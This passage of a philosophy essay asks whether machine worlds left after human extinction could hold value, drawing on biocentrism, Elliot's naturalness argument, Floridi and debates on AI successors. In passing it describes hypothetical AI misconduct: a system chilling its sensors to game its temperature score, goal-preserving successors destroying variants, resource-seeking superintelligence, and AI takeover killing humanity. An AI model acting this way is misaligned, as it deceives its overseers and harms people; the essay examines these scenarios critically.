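4. The beneficiary of those functions must therefore be the organism itself.
5. Therefore all living organisms have a good of their own.

The argument does not extend to a car, because the car fails premise 3. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air. Only carrying people is its function, and Moosavi thinks this is because carrying people is what we want from it. Without people and their purposes, nothing would make one of these effects the car's function and the others side effects. The car's ends are derivative in the stronger sense that they are ends only because of our purposes, however they came about. A Merino sheep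 is different. If the textile trade vanished, its long wool would lose its function for the trade, but its heart would still have the function of pumping blood.

This is the best attempt to explain what Taylor had in mind, and it handles synthetic organisms well. Moosavi acknowledges its limits. It depends on a controversial account of function, and many philosophers of biology still want one that makes no reference to value. It also doesn't show how to determine from the physical facts which things have interests or what those interests are. Instead, it shows what people already commit themselves to when they describe organisms in terms of functions. A sceptic can avoid that commitment by treating the language as useful shorthand, much as Singer did when he accused Taylor of taking metaphors literally.

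### Data centres with nobody left to serve

Suppose a company trained an AI system to run its data centres. The engineers had it attempt the work many times in simulation, scored each attempt, and adjusted it to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Humans have since died out. The system still replaces failed processors, sends robots to dig ore and make parts, builds new data centres, and copies its software into them. It feels nothing. All four accounts imply that an oak has a good of its own, but they differ on whether a knife does and on whether these data centres do.

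| What gives a thing a good of its own | An oak | A knife | The data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Varner) | Yes | No | Only if imperfect copies have competed |
| Any selection, including design (Basl) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance (Holm) | Yes | No | Probably, if they make their own parts |
| Functions that serve nobody outside it (Moosavi) | Yes | No | Unclear |

On Basl's account, the data centres would have ends even without any training, because engineers chose every pump and processor for a purpose. Training matters to the ends of the AI system. It resembles natural selection in that a behaviour persists because of its past effects. But engineers usually adjust a single system repeatedly, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce. Basl doesn't require such a population for artefacts, and he allows that designers can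 create ends by setting up processes that mimic natural selection, as breeders do, so training probably gives the AI system ends too.

He also says that a good theory must still explain how designers' intentions and actions combine to produce functions. This matters when the two conflict. Suppose the engineers wanted cool halls but scored the system on its temperature readings, and it learned to chill the sensors. If the engineers' intention determines the system's function, chilling the sensors is a malfunction. But if the scoring determines it, the system is working as it should, and a fire that doesn't warm the sensors doesn't interfere with that function.

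Varner's account excludes the data centres at first, and would always exclude them if the system copied itself perfectly. But the system may make small errors each time it copies itself. If some errors led to data centres that lasted longer or built more successors, those versions would become common, and after enough generations natural selection would have shaped the machines. Varner would then have to grant that they have interests, and so a good of their own, or insist that only living things can have interests, which is the claim his appeal to natural selection was supposed to support.

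Whether the upkeep counts as self-maintenance depends on how much of itself the system can replace. If it only installs spares that people left behind, it will stop when they run out, much as a clock stops when its spring runs down. A system that makes its own parts is more like an organism. The pumps cool the processors, the processors direct the robots, and the robots build new pumps, so each part helps keep the others going and lasts because of it. The system still needs sunlight and ore from outside, just as an oak needs sunlight and soil. Dry seeds come close to stopping, and some germinate after centuries, which weakens the objection that a data centre can restart after a year switched off whereas an organism that stops is dead.

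So the data centres could well meet the conditions that Holm and others set for organisms, even if Mossio and Bich are right that hardly anything outside biology does. But the organisational account differs from Basl's on what is good for the data centres. The company built them to answer customers' requests. On Basl's account, that is still one of their ends, and they can no longer achieve it because the customers are extinct. On the organisational account, answering requests has no function now that nobody pays for repairs in return, so the lack of requests does not harm the data centres and even saves electricity.

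Moosavi's account is the hardest to apply because we must first decide whose ends the pumps now serve. She says that without us a car would have no functions, even if one popped into existence with every part in place. If the data centres are like the car, their functions ended with humanity. The pumps still push water round, but cooling is no longer their function.

The data centres may instead be like Merino sheep, which people bred for wool but whose hearts pump for the sheep's own benefit. An alien engineer who knew nothing of humans could pick out a faulty pump in a data centre and predict what would fail next. She would find it hard to describe the centre without saying what the pumps are for, and the only beneficiary she could name would be the system itself. But her correct predictions don't show that anything is better off when the pumps work, because she could also work out what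 a candle flame needs without thinking that the flame has a good of its own.

We can't use Moosavi's account to choose between the comparisons, because it relies on judgements we already make about functions. People formed those judgements when every machine had an owner or a user. Whether someone sees the pumps as serving the data centres' own good or as just moving water depends on whether they already think the data centres have such a good.

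Anyone who prefers the comparison with the sheep must also identify what benefits. If the AI system directs the network as a brain directs a body, the network is the beneficiary and the AI system is one of its organs. If the software can move to new buildings and abandon the old ones, the buildings seem more like a hermit crab's discarded shell than part of the beneficiary. Biologists face similar puzzles about ant colonies and coral, but the answer is usually obvious for an oak.

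### What a welfare would be worth

In Basl's version of the last-man case, as Moosavi describes it, the last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. Basl thinks she has no obligation to spare them. He also thinks artefacts have the same kind of welfare as plants, so he concludes that this kind of welfare gives neither of them moral status.

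Even people who are convinced that Routley's last man wrongs the plants will rarely reverse the argument and conclude that the woman wrongs her corkscrews, because they are much surer that she doesn't. But Moosavi points out that the woman may have no duty to the corkscrews because nothing is good or bad for them, and in that case we can't infer anything about plants from her freedom to destroy them. The last man may also do wrong for a reason unrelated to the plants' welfare, such as their beauty. Basl's case is least convincing for machines that rebuild themselves, since people who feel sure about corkscrews may hesitate over such machines.

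In earlier work, Basl gave two reasons not to worry about the interests of machines. People normally use machines as their designers intended, which is already good for the machines, and people's psychological interests always take precedence. Moosavi doubts that even our weakest whims should outrank everything that is good for a machine, if anything is good for a machine at all. Neither reason applies to the machine world, which has no people to use the machines and no conscious beings whose interests could outrank theirs.

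*A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* reaches the opposite conclusion from Basl's. It ranks beings in a pyramid, with moral agents at the top, then sentient beings, then things that only have a good of their own, and it argues that some intelligent machines have about as much moral status as plants and trees. The two views differ on whether having a good of one's own is enough for moral status, but both treat plants and some machines alike.

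A biocentrist who thinks trees have a good of their own because they maintain themselves should probably say the same of self-maintaining data centres. She would then have to say that the last human wrongs the data centres by shutting them down for no reason, just as the last man wrongs a nettle by pulling it up. The wrong may be small. If Taylor is right that every organism has the same inherent worth, and the data centres form a single self-maintaining system, then a network that covered a continent would have the same inherent worth as one nettle.

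## Do natural origin, wildness and beauty carry over to a world of machines?

Someone may value a forest because nobody planned it, because it has stood for ten thousand years, or because of how it looks in fog. These are reasons to value the forest as a whole, and they would hold even if nothing were ever good or bad for a plant. We therefore have to ask separately whether they also apply to machines.

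### A perfect copy of a forest

Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), argued against the claim mining companies make that they can clear a stretch of dunes, extract the rutile (a titanium ore), and then rebuild and replant the dunes, so that any loss of value is temporary. He called this claim the restoration thesis. Elliot thought the new dunes would be worth less than the old ones even if the company rebuilt them so well that a close inspection found no trace of the mine. Part of an area's value, he argued, comes from its being natural, by which he meant roughly "unmodified by human activity", and no company can restore that.

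Elliot thought that an engineer who might call two places equally valuable because they are alike in every detail is assuming that a thing's past cannot affect its value. He gave examples in which it seems to. A man expects a Vermeer for his birthday and is disappointed to learn that he has an exact replica of one that no longer exists. Another man treasures a delicate carving until he discovers that a person was killed to get the bone. Elliot added that if somebody secretly swapped a real Vermeer for a perfect replica, the owner would lose something valuable without knowing it. If he is right, this kind of loss can occur without anyone ever noticing, so it could also occur in a world with nobody in it.

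*"Faking Nature": A Review* objects to Elliot's comparison of restoration with forgery because forgery is a kind of deception, whereas people who restore a forest need not deceive anyone. This is true, but the man with the replica is disappointed even after he learns the truth. The review's better objection is that some people value natural areas more than restored ones, but it does not follow that natural areas *are* more valuable. The gap between being valued and being valuable is smaller for Elliot than for most philosophers, because he thought that things have value only if somebody values them. An objectivist about value would need a further argument.

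Andrew Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, also rejected the comparison with forgery. He distinguished malicious restoration, which a company offers as an excuse for damage it wants to do, from benevolent restoration, which repairs damage already done. Some of the distaste for the mining company's dunes may be distaste for the excuse, just as some of the reaction to the last man is a reaction to his character.

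Elliot thought naturalness was only one source of value among several, and he pointed out that disease is natural and bad. He also thought that artificially turning an utterly barren landscape into something richer may be good. He imagined a wilderness lover, John, whose captors take him blindfolded to a forest of plastic gum trees, and compared this with taking him to a real forest replanted after strip-mining. Both trips give John less than he wants, but Elliot thought the replanted forest contains "incomparably more of value" than the plastic one. On this view, a machine world would lack the value that comes from a natural origin, but it could still have value of other kinds.

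Elliot's definition of "natural" also needs a small change. If "natural" means only that humans have not interfered, then a planet covered in alien-built robots is as natural as the Amazon. Elliot presumably wanted to exclude the work of any designer.

### Things that exist for a purpose

Eric Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, distinguished artefacts from natural things much more sharply. He argued that an artefact exists only because somebody had a purpose for it. Nobody designed the mountain lion for a purpose, even though people say that it regulates the deer population. Katz then borrowed Kant's rule that we must never treat persons merely as means. He thought that artefacts are always means to human ends, but that natural things can be ends in themselves because they exist independently of our projects.

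Katz included rocks, rivers and canyons among these natural things, so being alive is not what matters to him. He excluded domesticated animals, engineered species and tree plantations. He even objected to "sustainable forestry", in which foresters manage woodland on ecological principles. He argued that a forest becomes an artefact once people redesign it, even if they aimed only to copy nature. Steyn's doctoral thesis, *The Value of Technology Versus Nature* (2023), contrasts this nearly all-or-nothing view with Elliot's view that things can be more or less natural. Steyn sides with Elliot, observing that selective breeding seems less natural than wild breeding but more natural than growing meat in a laboratory.

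Katz admitted that purpose alone does not make something an artefact. Parents may plan a child, but he did not think children are artefacts. He did not explain the difference in detail. One natural explanation is that a child goes on to live her own life, whatever her parents' reasons for having her. If that is the reason, a machine might also stop being a mere artefact once nobody's purposes governed it.

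Katz would reply that artefacts do not develop in this way. He wrote that "human artefacts do not evolve", and that if he said his personal computer had evolved from earlier ones, he was speaking in metaphors. He was right about his computer, because engineers decided on every change. His claim would not apply to a machine that copied itself imperfectly with nobody correcting the copies.

His objection to artefacts is partly about their origin and partly about control. He thought people dominate nature when they stop it from following its own "independent and unplanned courses of development". After human extinction nobody would dominate anything, but the machines would still have begun as somebody's tools. The dingo helps test which complaint matters more. Most people would call it a wild animal, although its ancestors were probably domestic dogs that people took to Australia thousands of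 years ago. This suggests that a lineage bred for human use can become wild rather than remain an artefact for ever.

### A break in the line of descent

Aldo Leopold opened *A Sand County Almanac* by asking readers to reappraise things "unnatural, tame, and confined" in terms of things "wild, natural, and free". Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, admitted that this contrast is hard to apply. A restored wetland probably takes more planning than a supermarket car park, yet environmentalists campaign for the wetland and against the car park. So they cannot be objecting to the amount of human intention in a thing.

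Preston proposed a different line, based on Darwin's principle of descent through modification. A pigeon breeder starts with living pigeons and changes them a little, and a genetic engineer who puts a firefly gene into a tobacco plant also starts with a living plant. Every organism bred or engineered in these ways therefore has an unbroken chain of living ancestors going back about 3.6 billion years. Synthetic biologists hope instead to assemble a whole genome from standard pieces of DNA with known effects. An organism made this way would have no ancestors. The Venter Institute's bacterium doesn't clearly cross Preston's line, because its synthetic genome was largely a copy of a natural one.

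Preston acknowledged that his argument applies only to people who already value evolutionary history, as Leopold did when he called the yearly return of the cranes to their marsh "the ticking of the geologic clock". For them, a data centre is worse than an engineered bacterium. The data centre is causally connected to evolution, since evolved humans built it, but it does not descend from any organism.

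Suppose that life began independently on another planet and has been evolving there for two billion years. An admirer of evolutionary history would surely be thrilled by it. So she values long evolutionary histories in general, rather than Earth's in particular. Machines cannot join the history of life on Earth, but that alone doesn't stop them from starting a history of their own.

### Frog cells and other made organisms

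In *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?* (2012), Ronald Sandler asked whether an organism has less intrinsic value because somebody made it. According to Steyn, Sandler answered that it depends on the kind of value. A synthetic organism may lack some of the value that comes from being natural. But if organisms matter because things can be good or bad for them, being made doesn't make them matter less. An injury, for example, is still bad for a sheep that people bred for wool.

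Katz and Taylor can reach opposite verdicts on an engineered plant without disagreeing about the facts, because Katz is concerned with where the plant came from and Taylor with what would harm it. Sandler's argument applies to machines only if they have a good of their own.

Some things are hard to classify as either natural or artificial. In *How to Deal with Hybrids in the Anthropocene?*, Hoły-Łuczaj and Blok (2019) proposed treating these as a third category, hybrids. Their examples include "roborats" (rats that people steer through implanted electrodes) and fuel cells in which microbes turn organic matter into electricity.

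In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj use the xenobot, a hybrid of organism and machine, to argue that environmental ethicists should admit intelligent machines to the moral community. To make one, researchers have a computer generate designs for a tiny body, test them on a task and improve the best ones. They then build the winning designs from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. Xenobots can move through water and heal after damage, and one version could make copies of itself.

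Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj separated whether machines *could* have moral status from whether they *should*. To answer the first question, they looked for a standard so strict that any environmental ethicist would have to accept whatever met it. The candidate must be a living individual that pursues biological goals such as preserving itself. They thought xenobots qualify. But when they restated the standard, they added that the candidate must be natural, meaning that it came into existence without human intervention. Xenobots plainly fail that condition, which Katz would insist on.

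They argued that machines should have moral status partly because humans have altered the planet so thoroughly. If climate change and pollution reach everywhere, they said, nature and technology are no longer separate, and it is arbitrary to exclude technology from moral concern. They also pointed to traditions that don't limit moral status to living things, such as Shinto, in which man-made objects can have a spirit. These are good reasons to doubt that the boundary between nature and technology is sharp, but they don't show that an ancient forest and a hall of servers are the same kind of thing.

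Under Leopold's ethic, xenobots might also deserve consideration as contributors to the biotic community if they helped keep it healthy by cleaning up pollution. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj accepted that xenobots could not yet do this. They therefore preferred to give xenobots consideration simply because they exist as part of the physical environment, and then to take account of everything xenobots can do. They concluded that it is wrong, without a good reason, to stop a xenobot from moving, healing or copying itself.

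This conclusion is reasonable enough for a xenobot, but it is less helpful for the machine world. Xenobots are alive, and they fall on the acceptable side of Preston's line because their cells descend from frogs. An AI system is not alive and has no such ancestry. Hoły-Łuczaj had also argued in earlier work that only physical artefacts deserve consideration, because nobody can damage the physical integrity of a digital one. By that standard the data centre would count but the software running in it would not, although most people who care about AI successors care about the software.

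### Worth for everything that exists

The view that things deserve moral consideration because they exist is close to the central idea of information ethics, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi has developed since the late 1990s. Floridi treats everything that exists, including trees, people, databases and bridges, as an informational entity, meaning a structure that we can describe by its data and its interactions with other things. He thinks each has some worth just because it exists, though the worth may be minimal and other considerations can easily override it.

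Floridi presents this as the next step after biocentrism. Biocentrists replaced the capacity to suffer with something more basic, life, and he replaces life with being. In his theory the basic evil is "entropy", by which he means the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational entities, not entropy in the physicist's sense. People ought not to cause it, ought to prevent and remove it where they can, and ought to help informational entities flourish.

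One of Floridi's examples resembles Routley's. In a dump that nobody visits, a boy amuses himself by throwing stones to smash the windscreens of old cars that nobody will ever want. Floridi expects most people to think the boy is doing something at least mildly wrong. Hill would probably reply that they are thinking about the boy's character. The asteroid test applies here too, since hardly anybody would think the world was worse if a hailstorm broke the same windscreens.

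The usual objection to Floridi's theory is that it gives value to too many things. If existing is enough to have value, the last man does some slight wrong when he crushes gravel, and a planet of slag has worth, as does a planet of servers. The philosopher Philip Brey argued in 2008 that Floridi had not shown convincingly that everything has intrinsic value. Brey suggested that many inanimate things deserve respect because of what they mean, or could mean, to people. On that view, a world with no people in it, now or ever again, would lose most of its claim to respect.

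Floridi can reply that he never meant this minimal worth to settle much, and that destroying a forest is a greater evil than destroying a slag heap because a forest is a far richer structure. On that reply, the forest matters mainly because of its richness, and the claim that everything has worth adds very little. To compare the machine world with a rock or a forest, we need to know what makes one structure richer than another and whether richness is valuable by itself.

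### Diversity, complexity and beauty

Steyn tested the value of diversity with his own version of the last man, who has wired almost the whole Earth with explosives and can spare only one of two islands. One has 10,000 creatures but only two species, a crab and a plant. The other has half as many creatures but many species. Steyn expects readers to think it worse to blow up the diverse island.

Even so, he denies that diversity adds value by itself. A wide range of opinions about whether to hurt an innocent child is no better than agreement, and a confusing body of law is no better for being complex. He concludes that diversity, complexity and integrity only increase the value of things that are already valuable for some other reason. His examples are not quite fair, because each involves something bad or tiresome. Attfield's diamond case is a better test, because the materials are neutral,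 and it supports the same conclusion. If Attfield and Steyn are right, ten thousand kinds of machine are no better than one kind unless the machines already have some value.

Steyn describes a proposal by Vidal and Delahaye for a single ethics covering extraterrestrial life, intelligent machines and cyborgs, based entirely on organised complexity. A machine world with enough organised complexity would have great value by that standard.

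Beauty may be easier to extend to machines. Steyn thinks it could add value by itself, and lifeless things, such as frost on a window, can be beautiful. But it is unclear how to judge the beauty of what machines make. Elliot pointed out that we assess a painting partly by the artist's intentions and place in a tradition, whereas nature has no author. We might judge a tower as architecture if a machine designed it to look graceful, but admire it as we admire a shell if the machine chose the same shape only to shed heat.

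Knowing a thing's origin can also change how it looks. Elliot had long admired a stand of tall, straight, evenly spaced mountain ash, but he thought less of it after learning that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burned down. The opposite could happen with machines. A steel lattice that looked merely tidy as an engineer's work might seem astonishing to someone who learned that it had arisen without a plan. But anyone who agrees with the later Moore that nothing is good unless it involves somebody's experience will give none of this any weight on a planet with nobody to see it.

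Steyn goes further than most in arguing that technology has intrinsic value. He admires spacecraft and very tall buildings for their own sake, as others admire forests. It is unclear whether he would value a world left to machines, because he counts a thing as technology only if it works for a user in the way its maker intended. By this definition, a broken microwave in a junkyard is junk, and every machine on a planet without people might be junk too, unless the machines themselves count as users.

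### From an ancient forest to a planet of paperclips

We can compare these views by starting with a forest and removing its features in stages. The following worlds contain no conscious beings, and nobody will ever visit them. The philosophers named in the table did not discuss all six cases, so many entries extend what they said.

| World | What has gone since the row above | Who could still find value in it |
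|---|---|---|
| Ancient forest | Nothing yet | Elliot, Katz, Preston, biocentrists, ecocentrists, Floridi |
| Replanted forest | Natural origin | Elliot (but less), Preston, biocentrists, ecocentrists, Floridi |
| Organisms built from scratch | Descent from earlier life | Elliot (less again), biocentrists, some ecocentrists, Floridi |
| Self-copying robots, after a million unplanned years | Life, at least in its familiar form | Admirers of wildness, anyone who thinks self-maintenance is enough, Floridi |
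| Machines with a fixed human goal | Wildness | Anyone who thinks self-maintenance is enough, Floridi |
| Identical paperclips | Activity and variety | Floridi |

In the replanted forest, people cleared the old trees and then planted the same species in the same places. Only Katz thinks this removes everything that made the forest valuable for its own sake. A biocentrist doesn't object to the new trees, though she may object strongly to the clearing of the old ones. The new trees also meet Preston's requirement, because the seedlings descend from wild trees.

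The plants in the next world look and grow like trees, but engineers assembled their genomes from standard parts. Preston objects at this point. The verdict under Taylor's theory is the same as before, because drought is as bad for these plants as for any others. Ecocentrists may disagree among themselves, since those who care about how land works can accept a forest that renews its soil, whatever its ancestry, but those who care about old lineages can't accept this one.

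Moving from engineered plants to robots changes two things at once, because the robots are not alive in the familiar sense and have had a million years without anyone directing them. To find out how much life matters, we should compare the robots with engineered plants that have also grown wild for a million years. Readers who strongly prefer the plants probably care about life, or about the look of green leaves, while those with no preference may have valued the forest mostly for its wildness.

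In the fifth world, humans told the machines to make as many paperclips as possible, an example that Nick Bostrom made famous. The machines check each copy of their software against the original, so the goal never changes. Their factories may be intricate, and they may maintain themselves as well as the robots do. But the whole planet serves a purpose that people gave it, so Katz's objection applies in full, even though the people are dead and nobody needs the paperclips. It is unclear whether the goal's human origin matters, or only that it never changes. If the goal had arisen from a copying error and then never changed, many of us would probably find the planet just as dreary.

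Eventually the machines run out of ore and turn themselves into paperclips. Nothing on the planet now grows, repairs itself or differs from its neighbours. On Floridi's theory, each paperclip still has minimal intrinsic value. Katz and Elliot have reason to rank this planet below a bare rock, because the rock is natural. For a sentientist who accepts the value claim, the rock and all six worlds in the table are equally worthless.

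### How machines could become wild

Some of what people value in nature is missing from machines now but could develop later, as the robots in the fourth world show. If natural selection acted on the robots' copying errors, as it might on the data centres' errors, the robots could diversify. After a hundred thousand years, one line might have stopped digging ore and started stripping parts from wrecks. Another might strip parts from working robots, and the descendants of those robots might have evolved armour. A biologist could then identify unplanned species and something like a food web.

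Such a world would have diversity, interdependent parts and an evolutionary history, and it would be wild in Katz's sense of following its own unplanned course. Today's data centres have none of these features, but nothing about silicon or steel rules them out. However, the robots would never descend from Earth's first organisms, and however long they ran wild, their line would still have begun in a factory. Elliot thought that even a forest that grows back by itself after strip-mining lacks the right continuity with the earlier forest, although he found less to object to in that case than when people replant it. He might say the same about the robots.

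Anyone who values forests mainly because they are wild and diverse should therefore be willing to see some value in the robots' world after a million years, but little or none on the day the last human dies. That value also depends on whether the machines stay diverse, since one fast-copying design might smother all the others, as the vine smothers the island, and leave a planet with very little variety.

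AI successors might also prevent the change. An organism cannot stop its offspring from mutating, but a computer can compare two copies of a program and correct every difference. Systems that act to preserve their goals would have good reason to do this, and to destroy any robot that had begun to vary. If they succeeded, the planet would not be a wilderness even after a million years, because they would have managed it throughout, much as Katz's foresters manage a wood.

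## What a world of machines would replace

Even if the robots lived outside human control and their planet came to have some value, it would not follow that anyone should give up the living Earth for it. Routley's last man chooses between a living planet and a ruined one, and nobody claims that the ruined one has value. AI successors would take over a planet that already has eight billion people, as well as animals, forests and reefs. Someone can agree that the machine world is better than bare rock and still think it would be terrible to replace the living Earth with it.

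### Some value and a fair exchange

Most arguments for valuing the machine world leave open how much it would be worth. Floridi finds minimal worth in everything, but he lets almost any other consideration override it. Even when G. E. Moore thought unseen beauty had some value, he called that value negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, so he would hardly have given up the people who could enjoy it.

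Philosophers also disagree about whether a replacement only has to be better than what it replaces. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. Some philosophers think mainly of the enormous number of good lives that people could still live. Others, including G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist, which may include humanity.

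If only the quality and number of lives matter, people should let themselves be replaced by anything that would live better. Finneron-Burns reports in *'Humanity'* that Derek Shiller argued for something close to this in 2017. He held that if artificial beings would have significantly better lives than humans, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. But his argument requires lives that are good for those who live them, so it supports a world of non-conscious machines only if a life can be good for a mind that feels nothing.

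Someone who wants to conserve what exists will not accept a slightly better substitute. Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, wrote that cherishing or protecting a thing does "not commit one to wanting to have more instances of it". Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people want to preserve without wanting more sphinxes. She adds that humanity is more like a forest than a sphinx, because its members die and others have to take their places. That gives people a reason to go on having children, but not to build machines.

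Cohen's attitude favours valuable things that already exist. At present that means conserving people and other living things, but it could one day mean conserving the machines. Suppose AI successors had been running for ten thousand years and could bring humans back only by dismantling themselves. If the machines had any value, someone who thinks like Cohen would have some reason to leave them alone.

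Loyalty is another reason to refuse the exchange. Finneron-Burns argues that humanity would end if machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything people do. Borrowing a distinction from Bernard Williams, she says that who does science and makes music may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can matter to us that humans do. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar point about families. Its author would not sterilise or kill relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder people.

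Loyalty to humans need not be human chauvinism, though the Routleys might have suspected it was. They objected to treating outsiders as inferior without a good reason, and a woman who won't exchange her brother for a kinder stranger need not think the stranger inferior. But loyalty to humans doesn't explain why anyone should mind losing the whales and the forests, which machines could also displace.

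### When machines do what the last people did

Suppose that humans have died out peacefully, and their AI successors need power and metal to run more copies of a system that proves theorems, which is a respectable purpose. They cover the plains with solar panels, dam the rivers and strip the seabed for ore. Their waste heat warms the coastal waters until the fish are gone.

Routley's last people did much the same for the sake of food, employment and peace of mind. Routley thought they behaved badly, but he never doubted that they mattered. So to excuse what the machines do to the planet, a defender would have to show more than that the machines matter too. She would have to show that their needs outweigh the living world, even though the last people's needs did not.

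She might point out that the last people would benefit only briefly before they died, whereas the machines could benefit for millions of years. This is a reasonable reply if machines can benefit from anything, because it makes them more like ordinary settlers. Settlers have cleared forests for farms for thousands of years, and most people don't think all of that was wrong. But even people who accept much of this clearing rarely think that settlers may take every forest and empty every sea.

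The machines could also put their panels elsewhere, such as on the Moon, and leave the Earth alone. The last-people case would then give nobody a reason to object. Counting on this would be unwise. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, cites Bostrom's view that a superintelligent AI would very probably seek ever more computing resources, because they are useful for almost any goal.

Perhaps a machine cannot do wrong, and so deserves no more blame for destroying a reef than a glacier does for scraping away a meadow. But the last human can still do wrong by leaving the machine on. If she knows that it will use the oceans for industry, she has a reason to shut it down even if she does not have a low opinion of machines.

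Sentientists can usually agree with her, since the real oceans are full of creatures that may be able to suffer. A sentientist who thinks that most wild animals have miserable lives might disagree. A reader who was unsure whether the last people did wrong should be about as unsure here, at least where only plants are at stake.

### What would be bad about a takeover?

Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad, so they judge a takeover by AI differently. Jan Narveson and others think extinction can be bad only because of what happens to the people alive at the time, so what the machines do afterwards doesn't affect their judgement. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have more victims. But if the AI gave people such good arguments against having children that everyone freely stopped, and the last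 person died of old age a century or so later, nothing bad need have happened.

Glannon (2021), in *A world without us*, argues that people who never come into existence have no interests, so extinction cannot deprive them of anything. He allows that it might be impersonally bad if there were no more good lives, but concludes that the world without us "will be good or bad for no one". That would be true of a world containing only non-conscious machines, but not of an Earth that still had deer, for which an AI takeover could be very bad.

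Other philosophers think most of the loss from human extinction lies in the future lives it prevents. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all future generations. A utilitarian who agrees would count the happiness of those future people as lost, and a world of non-conscious machines would replace none of it.

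The machine world might make up for some other losses. Parfit also described people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards justice. Someone who wants humanity's unfinished work completed may be glad that machines will finish the theory of the universe, if she doesn't mind that nobody will enjoy understanding it. It is harder to see how machines could continue progress towards justice, since it is unclear who in their world would be treated justly.

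How people define "humanity" also affects what they call extinction. Finneron-Burns notes that Bostrom defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so a planet of clever machines could count as humanity's survival. Bostrom would still call that outcome an existential catastrophe if it permanently and drastically reduced what intelligent life could achieve, and he thought a society with no conscious members was worthless. Whichever definition is used, eight billion people might die in the takeover.

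A third group thinks it would be better if humans no longer existed. David Benatar believes this because existence involves pain, whereas someone who never exists misses nothing. Some environmentalists believe it because people harm other species, which could recover if humans were gone. Nearly everyone in the group rejects killing as a means. The environmentalists would have no reason to welcome AI successors that kept mining and paving. Someone who follows Benatar's reasoning about suffering might prefer the machine world to the living Earth, because nothing in the machine world can be hurt.

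### Machines on a dead planet

Suppose instead that an incurable virus or a ruined climate has killed every living thing, so the machines displace nobody. They then need only be better than lifeless rock. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) proposed preparing successors for roughly this kind of disaster, as a fallback if humanity cannot save itself.

Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, copying their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections. Their model is Klara, a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. In the novel, a mother wants Klara to replace her daughter if the girl dies. The disaster would have to develop slowly enough to leave time to make the copies. Since nobody could copy billions of people, someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that machine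 learning could make these choices less contentious.

The robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça still argue that human extinction would destroy all the value in the existing world if no replicas remained, but only part of it if they did. The robots might behave morally, as Klara does when she gives up one of her components to try to save the girl. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until sentient beings existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that such robots would have more than instrumental value, though perhaps not intrinsic value.

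The claim that everything would be lost assumes that no sentient animals outlive the humans. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge in a footnote that the lives of any surviving sentient animals would keep some intrinsic value. If whales survived, for example, robots that disturbed them could leave the world worse than it would be without robots.

In a 2024 commentary, Walter Glannon asked whether creating successors could produce value. Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024) that non-sentient successors could have "instrumental value to an intrinsic value". Such successors could be witnesses to what humans had done and work towards bringing conscious life back or making machines conscious.

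A witness that experiences nothing is rather like a library without readers. The hope of bringing back consciousness is a better reason to build the robots, and a sentientist can accept it, because it values them as a means to conscious life. But it gives no value to the machine world, in which nothing ever becomes conscious. This reason applies only if the robots could succeed, and if they did, their planet would no longer be a machine world.

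Lavazza and Vilaça describe an Earth that has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life, so the robots would have to repair it before repopulating it, or else make conscious beings out of something other than carbon. New animals would also bring new suffering. In his 2021 essay, Glannon cites the philosopher Roger Crisp, who doubts it is obvious that we should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, given how much suffering the future may contain. Anyone who shares that doubt should also hesitate to restart evolution.

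Erler raised two main objections to the proposal. He suggested that people might do better to spend the effort on preventing extinction, including by making AI safe. He also argued that if a friendly network of successors could stop a rogue AI from interfering with it, the network could presumably stop that AI from killing everyone.

He also doubted that unfeeling successors would be worth much. He imagined a world of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, each advancing its own field with no conscious observer. He thought few people would choose extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if they wrote a great novel that neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read.

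He is probably right about the sleepwalker, but the example shows only what people want for themselves. Chalmers says he would certainly not choose to become a Vulcan, because a life without joy would be greatly impoverished, but he thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. Similarly, someone could dread becoming an unfeeling machine without thinking such a machine is worthless. Erler's world of AlphaZeros is the better test, although he presents it as a question and offers no further argument to people who answer differently.

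In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça replied that people could try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They compared the successors to an insurance policy and said that nobody should create them to hasten extinction. They conceded that a "zombie AI" that carried out orders blindly would not preserve the value humans have. They hoped for successors that would hand on the human heritage and help to create new conscious life, and suggested that these might include living brain tissue. This brings them closer to Erler, who thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

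The comparison with insurance holds only if the successors have no part in the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that an AI that killed everyone might be a "super-successor", because humans had made and educated it. Erler thought this unlikely, since in the usual scenarios such an AI is a tool pursuing its goal perversely, for example by giving everybody cancer to find a cure faster. Whatever the AI was like afterwards, it would have taken the planet from people still using it. *Why I am not a successionist* finds it understandable to take comfort in AI heirs if humanity's end is inevitable, but objects to choosing that end.

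### A thousand zombies and one chicken

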